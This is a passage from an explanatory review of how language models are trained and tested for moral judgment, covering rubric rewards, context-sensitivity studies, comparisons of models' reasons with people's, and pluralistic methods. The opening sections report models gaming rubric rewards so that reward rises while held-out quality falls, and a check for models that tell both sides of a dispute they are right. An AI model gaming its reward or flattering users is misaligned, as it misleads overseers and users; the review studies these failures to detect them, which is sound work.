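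The remedy is to group criteria and award a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If the refusal, its explanation and trust form one group, the answer that ignores the refusal drops to two points. When a 4-billion-parameter model was trained with the ordinary sum of points as its reward, its score on held-out criteria written by doctors fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Training with grouped criteria and conditions that void a whole group gave a score of 36.8, still well below the score before training.

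Other proposals vary the rubric during training or fix it beforehand. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so the model can't always rely on the same ones. *RubricArmor* (2026) simulates a model that exploits the rubric and fixes the weaknesses before training begins. Neither method has yet been shown to work for training models to give moral reasons, where the missing criterion is often the one that depends on an unusual fact.

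### Checks to run during training

A rising reward can accompany any of these failures, so a developer needs measurements that the reward doesn't include. Four of them are cheap enough to repeat every few dozen training steps:

| Check | How to run it on the ladder story | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Order reversal | Offer "wrong" before "not wrong", then swap them | The verdict changes |
| The other side | Have the man ask if he was wrong to take the ladder, then have the neighbour ask if she is wrong to object | The model tells both of them that they are right |
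| Held-out verdicts | Compare the model's verdicts with people's on cases kept out of training | The reward rises but agreement doesn't |
| Drift in wording | Track length, stock phrases and words such as "must" and "because" | Answers to different cases sound more alike |

Order reversal is the easiest check to pass for a bad reason, because a model that answers "wrong" to everything never changes its verdict. Passing it means little unless the model is also tested against held-out verdicts, which should include pairs like the two ladder stories.

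When retelling a dispute from the other side, the developer has to keep the facts the same. If the neighbour's version adds that she needed the ladder that afternoon, a different verdict may be correct. Adding a loaded premise, such as "since neighbours share everything", also tests whether the model repeats it. The model trained by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues would have looked successful if order reversal had been the only test.

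The held-out cases should be split into two sets, one for deciding when to stop training and one for measuring the final result. An and Du used the same 50 scenarios for both. Stopping early can matter a great deal. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with a weak judge, performance on an outside test peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training reward kept rising.

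Wording can drift even when the reward is designed to prevent it. The length penalty in the tournament compared each answer with others in its group, so when all eight grew longer together, none was penalized for the added length. Comparing each checkpoint with the untrained model would reveal the growth, but it is more useful to compare it with annotated rationales for the same cases, because a change in wording may also bring the model closer to how people explain themselves.

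## Testing whether verdicts shift with context as people's do

Held-out verdicts show how often a model agrees with people, but not whether the same facts move its verdicts and theirs. Finding that out takes several versions of one case:

1. Write a base case and have people judge it.
2. Change one fact that should matter, and have different people judge the result, so that nobody's first answer influences a second.
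3. Change one fact that shouldn't matter, using about as much text, and do the same.
4. Give the model each version many times in fresh conversations. Alternate the order of the options, since order alone can change a verdict, as De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found.
5. For people and for the model, subtract the share who answer "wrong" in the base case from the share in each new version, then compare these shifts.

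Suppose that in the base case a man takes his neighbour's ladder without asking, to clean his gutters. These figures are invented:

| Version | People answering "wrong" | Model answering "wrong" | People's shift | Model's shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 70% | 70% | | |
| He needs it to reach a child hanging from a window | 5% | 45% | −65 | −25 |
| She refused yesterday | 95% | 60% | +25 | −10 |
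| The ladder is red | 70% | 82% | 0 | +12 |

The model matches people exactly on the base case. A benchmark that stored only majority verdicts would show it matching them on all four cases, because its usual answer to the emergency is still "not wrong". But the emergency shifts the model's verdicts less than half as far as people's, the refusal shifts them in the wrong direction, and the colour shifts them when it should have no effect. δ-Rules-of-Thumb could supply facts for the second step, although it records the direction of a context's effect but not its size.

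### How far context moved 22 models

Sauter and Schirmer ran most of this test but left out the irrelevant change. They took 302 MoralChoice dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule, and had GPT-4o write up to three variations of each. In one dilemma, a gang is holding hostages and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The consequentialist variation adds that killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes, the emotional one adds a recording of the hostages' screams, and the relational one makes the hostages "your family". The researchers gave every version to 22 models available in November 2025 and collected 60 answers per model across three wordings and both option orders.

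Nearly all the models became more likely to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that rarely broke rules in the base cases shifted about as much as models that often did. Turning on reasoning in two of the models made little difference, except that Qwen3-8B's consequentialist shift fell from 17.5 points to 11.6.

Most models' verdicts shifted most when the scenario spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, but survey participants responded most to closeness and least to explicit benefits. The human ranking is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 5 to 19 points for closeness and 4 to 13 points for explicit benefits. The survey also told participants to go with their gut feeling, which may have reduced the effect of explicit benefits.

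### Whether base agreement predicts shift agreement

For the 20 dilemmas in the survey, Sauter and Schirmer compared models with people in two ways. Base agreement is the share of dilemmas on which the model and the participants both favoured the rule, both favoured breaking it, or were both divided. Shift agreement is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the dilemmas that moved people most also moved the model most, and 0 if there is no relationship. The table shows six of the models:

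| Model | Base agreement | Shift agreement: benefits | Shift agreement: suffering | Shift agreement: closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| OpenHermes-2.5 | 35% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Llama-2-7B | 30% | −0.04 | −0.24 | −0.21 |

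Across all 22 models in Sauter and Schirmer's results, base agreement has a correlation of about 0.6 with the average of a model's three shift scores. Models that agree with people on base cases therefore tend to shift more like people too. This suggests a closer link than Sauter and Schirmer describe, since they conclude that the two kinds of agreement are largely unrelated. OpenHermes fits their conclusion, and the exceptions to the overall trend are large enough that both kinds of agreement need to be measured.

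The survey is too small to support strong conclusions about any single model. If the 132 participants divided evenly among the four versions, about 33 people judged each one. When opinion is evenly split, the difference between two groups of that size has a standard error of about 12 points, which is as large as the average shift. Much of the variation in human shifts across dilemmas could therefore be chance, which no model could be expected to match. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation also has to exceed roughly 0.45 to be statistically significant, and only six of the 66 do.

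Models have to be compared with people case by case, because a model that shifts too much on one dilemma and too little on another can still have the same average shift as people. In a dilemma about banning a controversial social media user, explicit consequences moved people moderately, while some models reversed their choice completely. In another, where the agent was under military orders to stand down while civilians were at risk, all three variations moved people a lot and the models hardly at all.

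### Turning sensitivity up or down

Sauter and Schirmer also tried to adjust a model's sensitivity with activation steering, which changes the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They recorded these numbers, h, for a base dilemma and for its variation, and took the difference. Averaging the differences over many dilemmas, with more weight on those where the variation had moved the model further, gave a direction s. While the model answers new dilemmas, the method replaces h with

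h + α × s

and rescales the result to its original length. A positive α strengthens the effect of context and a negative α weakens it.

On 32 held-out dilemmas, each unit of α changed the average shift in Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts by about two percentage points. Across settings from −5 to 5, the model lost one to three points on general benchmarks. Written instructions to emphasise or ignore the context also worked, and they worked better for reducing the influence of explicit benefits, but they have no adjustable setting for the strength of the effect.

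Steering could help a developer who wants a legal tool to be less sensitive to personal ties than a personal assistant. It is less promising as a way to match people, because one setting of α moves every case in the same direction, and a model that overreacts to the ban and underreacts to the military order needs opposite corrections. The steering experiments also measured only the size of the model's shifts, not whether they came closer to those in the survey.

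### Reporting a stranger or a relative

Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, varied two facts together. Someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary, at one of four levels of severity. The fraud, for example, ranges from padding a travel expense by $20 to padding a department's budget by $20,000. The wrongdoer is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a family member. Six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered three questions about each case:

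| Question | What it asks for | Average share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Is it right to report it? | A moral verdict | Above 90% |
| Do people report it? | A prediction | About 50% |
| Do you report it? | The model's own decision | Above 90% |

On all three questions, the models' answers favoured reporting more as the crime got worse and less as the relationship to the wrongdoer got closer. Predictions varied widely with both severity and closeness, while verdicts and decisions mostly stayed near the top of the scale. The models evidently account for family loyalty when predicting behaviour, but it has little effect on their verdicts about what is right.

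A mismatch between the model's verdict and a prediction of behaviour isn't necessarily a failure, because a person can believe that reporting her brother is right and still not do it. The test should compare the model's answer to "Is it right?" with people's answers to the same question, not with predictions of what they would do.

The paper comes close to making that comparison. Four annotators judged 80 of the cases, and their answers had an average rank correlation of 0.94 with the models' predictions of what people do. But according to the paper, the annotators decided whether each case *should* be reported, which is a question about what is right. If people's "should" answers vary as much as the models' predictions do, the models' nearly constant verdicts are too rigid. Four annotators are too few to establish that they do, especially as the paper describes them as hired in one passage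 and as members of the research team in another.

### Too rigid or too easily moved

A model can fail this kind of test by keeping its verdict when a relevant fact changes, as most models did with the order to stand down, or by changing its verdict because of an irrelevant fact. Keeping the same verdict is a failure only if people change theirs, and in cases of obvious wrongdoing the survey participants hardly changed theirs either.

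Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they didn't test irrelevant changes. All three of their variations favour breaking the rule, so a model that favoured breaking it more whenever a story got longer would look sensitive to context. This is less of a problem for the relational version, which adds only a word or two.

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, placed unrelated stories, such as one about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before moral scenarios. In clear-cut cases, unpleasant stories lowered the average probability that Llama-3.2-3B would choose the moral action by more than 30 percentage points, but neutral stories lowered it too. Compared with neutral stories, the largest drop in any model was a little over 10 points, so much of Llama's drop came from adding any story. GPT-4.1 was steadier, with no significant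 change when it judged other people's acts. Instructions to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and reasoning reduced the effect without removing it.

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) altered 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole and gave them to four models from 2025 or earlier:

| Change to the post | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
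| A small edit, such as different weather | 7.5% |
| An added cue, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| The same events from another point of view | 24.3% |

They attribute the effect of small edits to noise, because the models gave inconsistent verdicts on 8.3% of unaltered posts. But that figure counts posts where three repeated answers were not all identical, while the table compares one new answer with the model's usual one. Three answers have more chances to differ, so the 8.3% overstates the noise in the table. For GPT-4.1, 7.3% of verdicts changed after small edits, but repeated answers differed on only 3.9% of unaltered posts, so some of the edits probably did change the verdict.

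Point of view has a much larger effect, but some of it may come from the prompt rather than the story. The researchers write in one part of the paper that they tailored the prompt to each format, and in a separate experiment, just asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. The base case and its variations should therefore use exactly the same question.

Deciding which of the added cues are irrelevant can be hard. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is evidence of a habit, so a different verdict might be reasonable. "I don't think I did anything wrong here" adds only the narrator's opinion, but when it replaced the closing question in a post by a man who had questioned his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea, three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. The hostages' screams are an intermediate case, since anyone could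 guess that hostages are terrified.

Irrelevant facts affect people too. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less helpful. Neither their study nor van Nuenen and Sachdeva's asked people to judge the altered cases. If people also judge a story differently when someone else tells it, a model can't both match them and ignore the change. It would then make sense to report both how far the model's shift is from people's and how far it is from zero.

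### When a rationale mentions the new fact

A model can repeat the changed fact from the prompt whether or not it affected the verdict, so finding that fact in the rationale doesn't show that the verdict is sensitive to context. In one of Kim and colleagues' cases, o3-mini said that it was right to report a best friend for burglary because personal relationships "shouldn't outweigh" the responsibility to act. It could have written this because it gave the friendship some weight, but not enough to change the verdict, or because it attaches the same stock phrase to any crime by someone close.

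Counting words can make this worse. Kim and colleagues used a dictionary to sort the words in each rationale by moral foundation, and found that loyalty words became more common as the wrongdoer got closer. But the dictionary lists "family" as a loyalty word, so a rationale that merely restates that the wrongdoer is a family member counts as an appeal to loyalty. A trained classifier gave a similar pattern, although it may respond to the same words.

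A model can also give weight to an irrelevant fact in its rationale. In Shaw and colleagues' study, Qwen3-4B reasoned that an earlier experience with an untidy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood, and treated this as relevant to an unrelated moral choice.

A better check is to find the point where the verdict changes. Suppose a model recommends reporting a stranger once a fraud reaches $200. If closeness affects the verdict, the threshold should be higher for a sibling, perhaps $2,000. If it is $200 for both, the relationship had no measurable effect on the verdict, however often the rationales mention it. The test must include offences mild enough that the model sometimes advises against reporting, because a model that always recommends reporting gives no thresholds to compare.

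## Comparing a model's reasons with people's reasons

A model's rationale can mention the fact that changed the verdict and still give a different reason for the verdict than most people would. In the story where the neighbour had refused to lend her ladder, a model might object that taking it was rude, while most people might object that it was hers and she had said no. To detect such differences, researchers need comparable reasons from people and models for the same cases. Two studies from 2026 collected such reasons, one with fixed categories and one with free text. In both, the models' reasons were more uniform than people's.

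### The same verdict for different reasons

Machidon and colleagues chose 500 cases from ETHICS, 100 from each of its five parts, leaving out cases that a reader could settle from surface wording or practical plausibility. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each case and chose reasons from lists that covered everyday wrongs, excuses, and claims about what someone deserves. Seven models then answered the same questions and chose from the same lists. Three were commercial models that the paper calls frontier models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2), and four were smaller open models.

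The frontier models matched the annotators' majority verdict in 88.3% to 88.9% of cases. Pairs of annotators agreed 88.1% of the time, but the similar figures don't show human-level agreement, because the first measures agreement with a majority and the second measures agreement between individuals. With three annotators and two possible verdicts, 88.1% agreement between pairs means that the annotators were unanimous in about 82% of cases and split two to one in the rest. An average annotator therefore sided with the majority about 94% of the time, partly because each annotator's own vote counted towards it.

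The paper's kappas of about 0.85 for the frontier models also look too high. With two possible verdicts and 88.9% agreement, kappa can't exceed about 0.78. The higher values could be explained if the calculation pooled verdicts from all five parts. That would lower the agreement expected by chance, because random answers would then include impossible ones, such as "option A" for a question about an excuse.

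The next table compares the reasons. The top two rows give Jaccard overlap, and the bottom two give the share of pairs that made the same single choice.

| What they chose | People with people | People with models | Frontier models with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday wrongs | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Principles, excuses | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| What is wrong or right with an excuse | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
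| Why someone does or doesn't deserve something | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

If we treat people's overlap with one another as the ceiling, the models reached 83% of it on everyday wrongs and between 85% and 89% in the other three rows. Most of the gap between the models' score and a perfect score reflects differences among people, and only 0.07 is attributable to the models.

A model can overlap with people more than people overlap with one another, so the human score isn't a true ceiling. Suppose two annotators choose respect and the third chooses promise-keeping. The three pairs of annotators overlap by 1, 0 and 0, an average of 0.33. A model that chooses respect overlaps with the annotators by 1, 1 and 0, an average of 0.67. A model that always picked the most popular reason would therefore beat the human score. The frontier models often agree with one another, which could have raised their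 scores if the reasons they shared were also the most popular among people. The score of 0.350 suggests that they often weren't, but it pools all seven models, so the weaker ones may have lowered it.

### Which reasons models overuse

Machidon and colleagues also found that, for everyday wrongs, both people and frontier models chose harm most often, though it made up a larger share of people's choices (41.3%) than of the models' (34.7%). Respectfulness made up 18.4% of people's choices and 25.7% of the models'. People cited promise-keeping and truthfulness more often than the models did.

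The difference was larger for excuses. People most often marked an excuse as irrelevant to the duty (37.9%), while the frontier models most often marked it as morally wrong (57.0%). In one case, someone is reminded to walk the dog soon and replies that he walked him yesterday. All three annotators rejected the excuse as irrelevant, but several models called it morally wrong. A model that responds this way will scold users for excuses that most people would just find unconvincing. For excuses, people chose the principle of promise-keeping most often (26.9%), while the models chose it much less, more often choosing the principles of harm, respectfulness and justice.

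The paper's conclusion that models emphasize harm more than people do holds for excuses, but in the counts for everyday wrongs, people emphasize harm more than models do.

For claims about what someone deserves, people chose "deserved" in 52.0% of cases and "not deserved" in 37.3%, while the frontier models chose "deserved" in 44.0% and "not deserved" in 46.0%. In one case, a speaker says he deserves good publicity from a customer for selling him a nice truck. All the annotators found this reasonable, apparently as a fair return for good service, but the frontier models did not.

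These counts can match people's even when every individual reason is wrong. Suppose people cite respect in the ladder case and promise-keeping when a man forgets to collect his friend from the station. A model that swaps the two reasons would have the same totals as people but share no reasons with them in either case. The counts are useful for spotting a model's habits, but overlap within each case is a better test of whether its reasons fit. A model's verdicts may not show its habits or whether its reasons fit. Claude and Gemini matched the majority verdict almost equally often, but Gemini's mix of reasons was considerably further from people's.

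### When people disagree about the verdict

A majority verdict hides how large the majority was. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, kept the full split of opinion. Their Moral Dilemma Dataset contains 1,618 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole with 51,776 judgments, about 32 per dilemma, each with the commenter's explanation. Ten models, none newer than early 2025, answered each dilemma as many times as people had. For each dilemma, the measure is

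gap = |share of people who accept the act − share of model answers that accept it|

If 14 of 20 people accept an act and 19 of 20 model answers do, the gap is |0.70 − 0.95| = 0.25. Both majorities accept the act, so a test that compares only majority verdicts would give the model full marks.

OpenAI's models had an average gap of about 0.25, the smallest of any model family. Russo and colleagues reduced it to 0.22 by mixing answers from all ten models, which they call a council. Giving the models an age and gender to imitate didn't help. The gap was small on dilemmas where more than 90% of people agreed, but on the most evenly divided ones it rose to about 0.30 for the council and 0.34 for OpenAI's models.

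Russo and colleagues conclude that alignment deteriorates sharply as people disagree more. Part of this pattern comes from the measure itself. The table shows the approximate gap for two imaginary models, ignoring chance variation:

| Share of people in the majority | Always gives the majority verdict | Tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 85% | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
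| 65% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 55% | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The dataset has almost equal numbers of dilemmas at each level of consensus, so a model that always gives the majority verdict and one that flips a coin would both have an average gap of 0.25. OpenAI's models scored about the same, so their average doesn't show which of the two they resemble. The breakdown by consensus shows that they did best where people agreed, which makes them more like the model that always gives the majority verdict. Their main fault on divided dilemmas may be that they keep giving one answer, rather than that they pick the wrong one.

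### A narrower set of values

To compare the explanations, Russo and colleagues used a model that names the values a text appeals to. It produced 3,783 different expressions, including "emotional well-being of Michael". Automatic clustering and five human reviewers reduced these to 60 values.

People and models shared nine of their ten most common values, including autonomy, care, respect and honesty. But the top ten made up 81.6% of all the values models mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people. (If all 60 values were equally common, any ten would make up 16.7%.) Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. People brought up inclusivity, convenience, communication and child welfare more often than models did.

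Some of this difference may come from the format. The prompt asked the models for a "concise explanation", while people wrote whatever they liked in a forum comment, which leaves more room for remarks about convenience. Thousands of commenters will also vary more than ten models. But the result fits what Machidon and colleagues found with fixed categories, where format can't explain the difference.

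### Dynamic Moral Profiling

Russo and colleagues' remedy, Dynamic Moral Profiling, prompts a model to judge each dilemma from many sets of priorities, which it samples from the values people actually mention:

1. Count how often each of the 60 values appears in people's explanations across the whole dataset. Call these frequencies G₀.
2. Sort the dilemmas by topic and fit separate frequencies for each topic, Gₜ ~ Dirichlet(αG₀). The Dirichlet distribution generates sets of frequencies that vary around G₀, and a larger α keeps them closer to it.
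3. For a dilemma with 32 human judgments, draw 32 value profiles from the frequencies for its topic. One profile might give honesty a weight of 0.5, family 0.3 and autonomy 0.2.
4. Give the model one profile at a time and instruct it to judge the dilemma entirely by that profile.
5. Compare the share of the 32 answers that accept the act with the share of people who did.

The profiles don't contain the verdict. For the gutter-cleaning story, the model's verdict would probably condemn the man if respect dominated the profile, and might excuse him if convenience did.

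The average gap was 22 percentage points with the council and fell to 8, which the paper reports as a 64.3% improvement. The share of mentions that went to the models' top ten values fell from 81.6% to 51.3%.

The value frequencies behind the 64.3% came from all the human explanations in the dataset, including those for the test dilemmas. This probably helped only a little, because each dilemma contributes little to the totals. The choice of α may have helped more. The published gap of 8.0 points comes from α = 10, the best of five settings. The gap was 13.7 points with α = 5 and 11.6 with α = 20.

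Russo and colleagues also tried the method on 300 further dilemmas that they hadn't used to build the list of values. The gap on these fell from 24 points to 11, an improvement of 54.2%. This is the better estimate, though the dilemmas still come from the same forum.

On the most divided dilemmas, the gap reportedly fell from 31 points to 5, which looks too good. With 32 independent answers per dilemma, chance alone should leave a gap of about 7 points, even if the model's probability of accepting the act exactly matched the share of people who accepted it. The researchers may have averaged several runs before measuring the gap, which would reduce the effect of chance.

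It is also unclear how much the content of the profiles matters. With α = 50, the profiles stay close to the overall frequencies and depend little on the topic, yet the gap still fell to 14.2 points, more than half of the full improvement. Telling a model to judge by varied priorities may be enough to change its usual answer, whatever those priorities are. Profiles based on the six foundations in one version of moral foundations theory brought no improvement, which counts against this explanation, but profiles drawn at random from the 60 values would test it directly.

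Because a user normally sees one answer rather than 32, Russo and colleagues merged several profiles into a single answer that presents a range of views. In a test, 100 participants rated these merged answers as more pluralistic (4.46 versus 4.11 on a seven-point scale) and preferred them overall in 51.6% of comparisons. The researchers call this preference statistically significant, but each participant made five comparisons, and in 500 comparisons a lead at least this large for either side would arise by chance about half the time.

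### People and models read different texts

Reddit offers dozens of explained judgments of the same real dilemma, which most datasets lack. But the people who comment there chose to take part, and they write in English on a forum with its own habits. They could also read earlier comments before writing theirs. Chen and colleagues found that seeing how others had voted changed people's verdicts and reasons, so the spread of opinion in the comments may differ from the spread among people who judge alone.

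A more serious problem is that the models judged rewritten posts, while the human judgments were about the originals. Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o mini retell each post and kept only the 7.2% of retellings that it never recognised as coming from the forum. They wanted to reduce models' tendency to side with the narrator and the risk that models would repeat patterns memorised from the large amounts of Reddit text they learn from.

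A separate group of 100 people answered questions about the content, such as who the narrator was and which action was in dispute. Readers of the retellings gave the same answers as readers of the originals 86% to 92% of the time. This shows the retellings kept the main facts, but nobody asked people to judge the retellings. Telling the same events from another point of view can change a model's verdict, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva found, and it might change people's too.

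In the printed examples, a model and the commenters could be judging different acts, and a gap between their judgments would then not be a moral disagreement. In one example, a 20-year-old supervisor writes up her 16-year-old sister, a new cashier, for breaking a rule nobody had told her about. The question in the prompt is whether "the main actor's behavior" is acceptable, and a reader could take either sister to be the main actor. In another, an injured woman struggles with the housework while her husband criticises her. The retelling describes "the husband's verbal abuse", which is already a judgment, and mentions nothing she did wrong.

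The published paper reports that 63% of comments condemn the narrator and 27% are supportive, but Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reversed these figures in an earlier version. Anyone who reuses the dataset should check which version is right, because a model that accepts almost everything would look much better under one than the other.

### Similar verdicts, different motives

People's reasons often include what they think someone's motive was. A man who takes a ladder to annoy his neighbour seems worse than one who takes it to save himself a trip to the shop. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) tested whether models that judge a person's character as people do also attribute the same motives to that person.

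In their scenario, a doctor learns that a colleague has billed a health insurer for treatments that never took place. He or she keeps quiet, or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two groups, of 125 and 742 people, had already rated the doctor's character and motives on six-point scales for an earlier study. Wu and Dreher collected 200 sets of ratings from each of five models for each version of the story. The table shows how much the average rating changed when the doctor reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet, with the smaller group of people for comparison:

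| Rating | People | Range across five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acted from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanted to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Acted from self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wanted to harm the colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

Both people and models rated the doctor's character higher when the doctor reported the fraud, and both gave higher ratings to duty as a motive. People also gave higher ratings to hostility, but not to a wish to help others. Every model gave higher ratings to the wish to help, and none raised its hostility ratings as much as people did. People who rated hostility higher also tended to rate the doctor's character lower, and this link was weaker in four of the five models than in people.

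Rescaling the models' ratings wouldn't fix this, because they differ from people's ratings on which motives the act reveals. A model with this tendency might tell a nurse considering reporting a colleague that everyone will see her as caring, when some coworkers would suspect a grudge.

The study used a single scenario, and Wu and Dreher didn't preregister their analysis. Many of the models' ratings were at the top of the scale, which can make a statistical link look weaker than it is. The difference in the wish to help is the safest result, since all five models showed it.

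### Expert criteria

Another option is to compare models with experts instead of the public. For *MoReBench*, researchers recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy, nearly two-thirds of whom had doctorates. These experts wrote at least 20 criteria for each scenario, and another expert reviewed each list. Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically harmful).

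Suppose the criteria for the gutter-cleaning story are acknowledging the refusal (+3), explaining why it matters (+2), suggesting another way to get a ladder (+1) and advising the man to take the ladder secretly (−3). An answer that acknowledges the refusal and suggests renting a ladder earns 4 points for what it includes and 3 for the bad advice it avoids, so it scores 7 out of 9, or 78%. An empty answer scores 3 out of 9, because it also avoids the bad advice.

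A good set of criteria shouldn't favour one verdict. To check this, the researchers had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sides scored 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, so the criteria didn't noticeably favour either. The test is also demanding, since even experts writing about 500 words fell well short of a perfect score.

The researchers then graded the private reasoning of 14 models from 2025, using a language model as judge. The table shows what share of the criteria they met:

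| Type of criterion | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the relevant considerations | 52.7% | 32.1% | 69.1% |
| Reasons clearly | 53.6% | 32.1% | 71.0% |
| Weighs conflicting considerations logically | 47.9% | 26.9% | 65.1% |
| Helps the user decide what to do | 50.1% | 27.0% | 71.1% |
| Avoids harmful or illegal advice | 81.1% | 72.0% | 85.5% |

The paper's text gives the average score for logical weighing as 41.5%, but the 14 scores in its table average 47.9%. Models were therefore only slightly worse at weighing considerations than at finding them. Their higher score for avoiding harm may be partly automatic, as it was for the empty answer.

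Comparisons between models are less reliable because the researchers could read the full reasoning of the open models but generally only a summary for the closed ones. Longer text generally scored higher, so a low score for Gemini may partly reflect a short summary. The largest model in a family never scored highest until the researchers corrected for length.

A separate set of 150 scenarios tested how well models reason within a named moral theory. Models averaged 65.9% for Kant's deontology and 64.8% for utilitarianism, but 58.0% for virtue ethics and 56.7% for contractarianism, which bases morality on rules that self-interested people would agree to. A prompt that names a theory may therefore work better for some theories than for others.

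None of these scores measures how closely a model's reasons resemble those of ordinary people. An answer to the gutter-cleaning story could meet every expert criterion and still leave out the point most people would make first.

### What one-sided training removes

A developer who trains a model hard for a single target may lose more than variety in its usual answers. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) studied this using everyday decisions with two possible answers, one for each side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards each side of six values.

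The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, as intended. With more training, they also chose it more often when the prompt described the other side and told them to answer from it. This also happened on topics that weren't in the training data and, eventually, when the models answered in their own words.

When the models failed, it was usually because they could no longer match answers to the side they had been asked to take, and rarely because they refused. Dierking and colleagues then gave the Llama models a little extra training in matching answers to sides. Their ability to follow instructions for either side rose from near zero to over 90%, while their usual answers stayed mostly the same. The practice questions closely resembled the test, so some of the recovery may have come from familiarity with the format.

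These experiments suggest a risk for anyone who trains on majority verdicts and plans to add variety later through prompts. Dynamic Moral Profiling, for instance, only works if the model can still judge from priorities that aren't its own. But the experiments used deliberately one-sided training on cultural values, so they don't show that current assistants have lost this ability.

Dierking and colleagues also propose a training objective that rewards good answers but penalises a model when its mix of perspectives drifts from a chosen target. For a single prompt, the best solution gives each perspective s the share

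p(s) ∝ p₀(s)^(1−α) × q(s)^α

Here p₀ is the share that ordinary reward training would produce, q is the target share, and α runs from 0 (ignore the target) to 1 (match it exactly). This α is unrelated to the one in Dynamic Moral Profiling. Suppose ordinary training leads a model to accept an act in 95% of its answers, while 70% of people accept it. With α = 0.5, the two terms are √(0.95 × 0.70) = 0.815 for accepting and √(0.05 × 0.30) = 0.122 for rejecting. The model would accept the act 0.815 / (0.815 + 0.122) = 87% of the time, and the gap between the model and people would shrink from 0.25 to 0.17.

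The practical version matches the target across all relevant prompts combined, because estimating the mix for each prompt takes too many samples. That may suit broad cultural values, but it is a poor fit for moral dilemmas, because a model could reach a 70% target by accepting the wrong seven acts out of ten. Dierking and colleagues have tested this version in only two small experiments.

### Majority, spread or experts

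The majority verdict is a sensible target when an application needs one answer and most people agree. If 95% of people approve of the ladder rescue, a model that matched the full spread of judgments would condemn it 5% of the time. Majority verdicts also require fewer annotators, since three or five are often enough to identify a clear majority, while estimating a 70–30 split takes dozens.

The majority judgment is much less informative when people are divided. A 55–45 split and a 95–5 split produce the same label, and Dierking and colleagues warn that training can amplify a slight majority into a strong preference. Russo and colleagues add that people presumably seek advice most often about cases that divide opinion. The majority can also be worked out from the spread of judgments, but not vice versa. The spread is therefore the better target for measuring how well a model matches human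 intuitions, wherever there are enough judgments to estimate it.

The spread of people's judgments is a worse guide to what a model should tell any one person. If 30% of people condemn an act, a model that samples from the spread will tell three users in ten that they did wrong and reassure the other seven, although all ten did the same thing. It would be fairer to give all ten the same answer, describing the disagreement. For the gutter-cleaning story, the model might say that most people would object because the neighbour had refused, and that a few would excuse the man because he did no damage.

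Neither target can correct a mistake that many people share, and copying the spread of people's reasons also copies their prejudices and careless comments. Experts can require an answer to include a consideration that hardly any commenter raised, and the test with opposite conclusions suggests they can do this without dictating the verdict. But they are a narrow group too. About 74% of the *MoReBench* experts were men, and 83% came from the United States, Britain or Canada. Training in moral philosophy may help someone notice a bad argument, but it gives them no special authority over what other people should value. Expert criteria work best for checking the quality of an answer, alongside a comparison with people's reasons.

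| Use | Most suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Sorting clear-cut cases | Agreement with the majority verdict, with kappa |
| Predicting how a population would judge | Gap in the share who accept each act, broken down by consensus |
| Standing in for participants in psychology research | The same gap, plus motives and the links between ratings |
| Explaining a verdict to a user | Overlap of reasons within each case |
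| Finding stock reasons | Share of each category or value across many cases |
| Advising on a divided dilemma | Expert criteria, plus whether the answer covers people's most common reasons |
| Serving users with different values | Whether the model can follow each perspective when asked |

Most of these scores are hard to interpret without a human score for comparison. To get one for the gap, a researcher can split the people who judged each dilemma into two random halves and measure the gap between them. If there are 32 people and their opinions are evenly divided, the halves will differ by about 14 percentage points on average by chance alone, so a model that comes within 14 points of 16 people has done as well as another 16 people would.

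## Checking whether the stated reason explains the verdict

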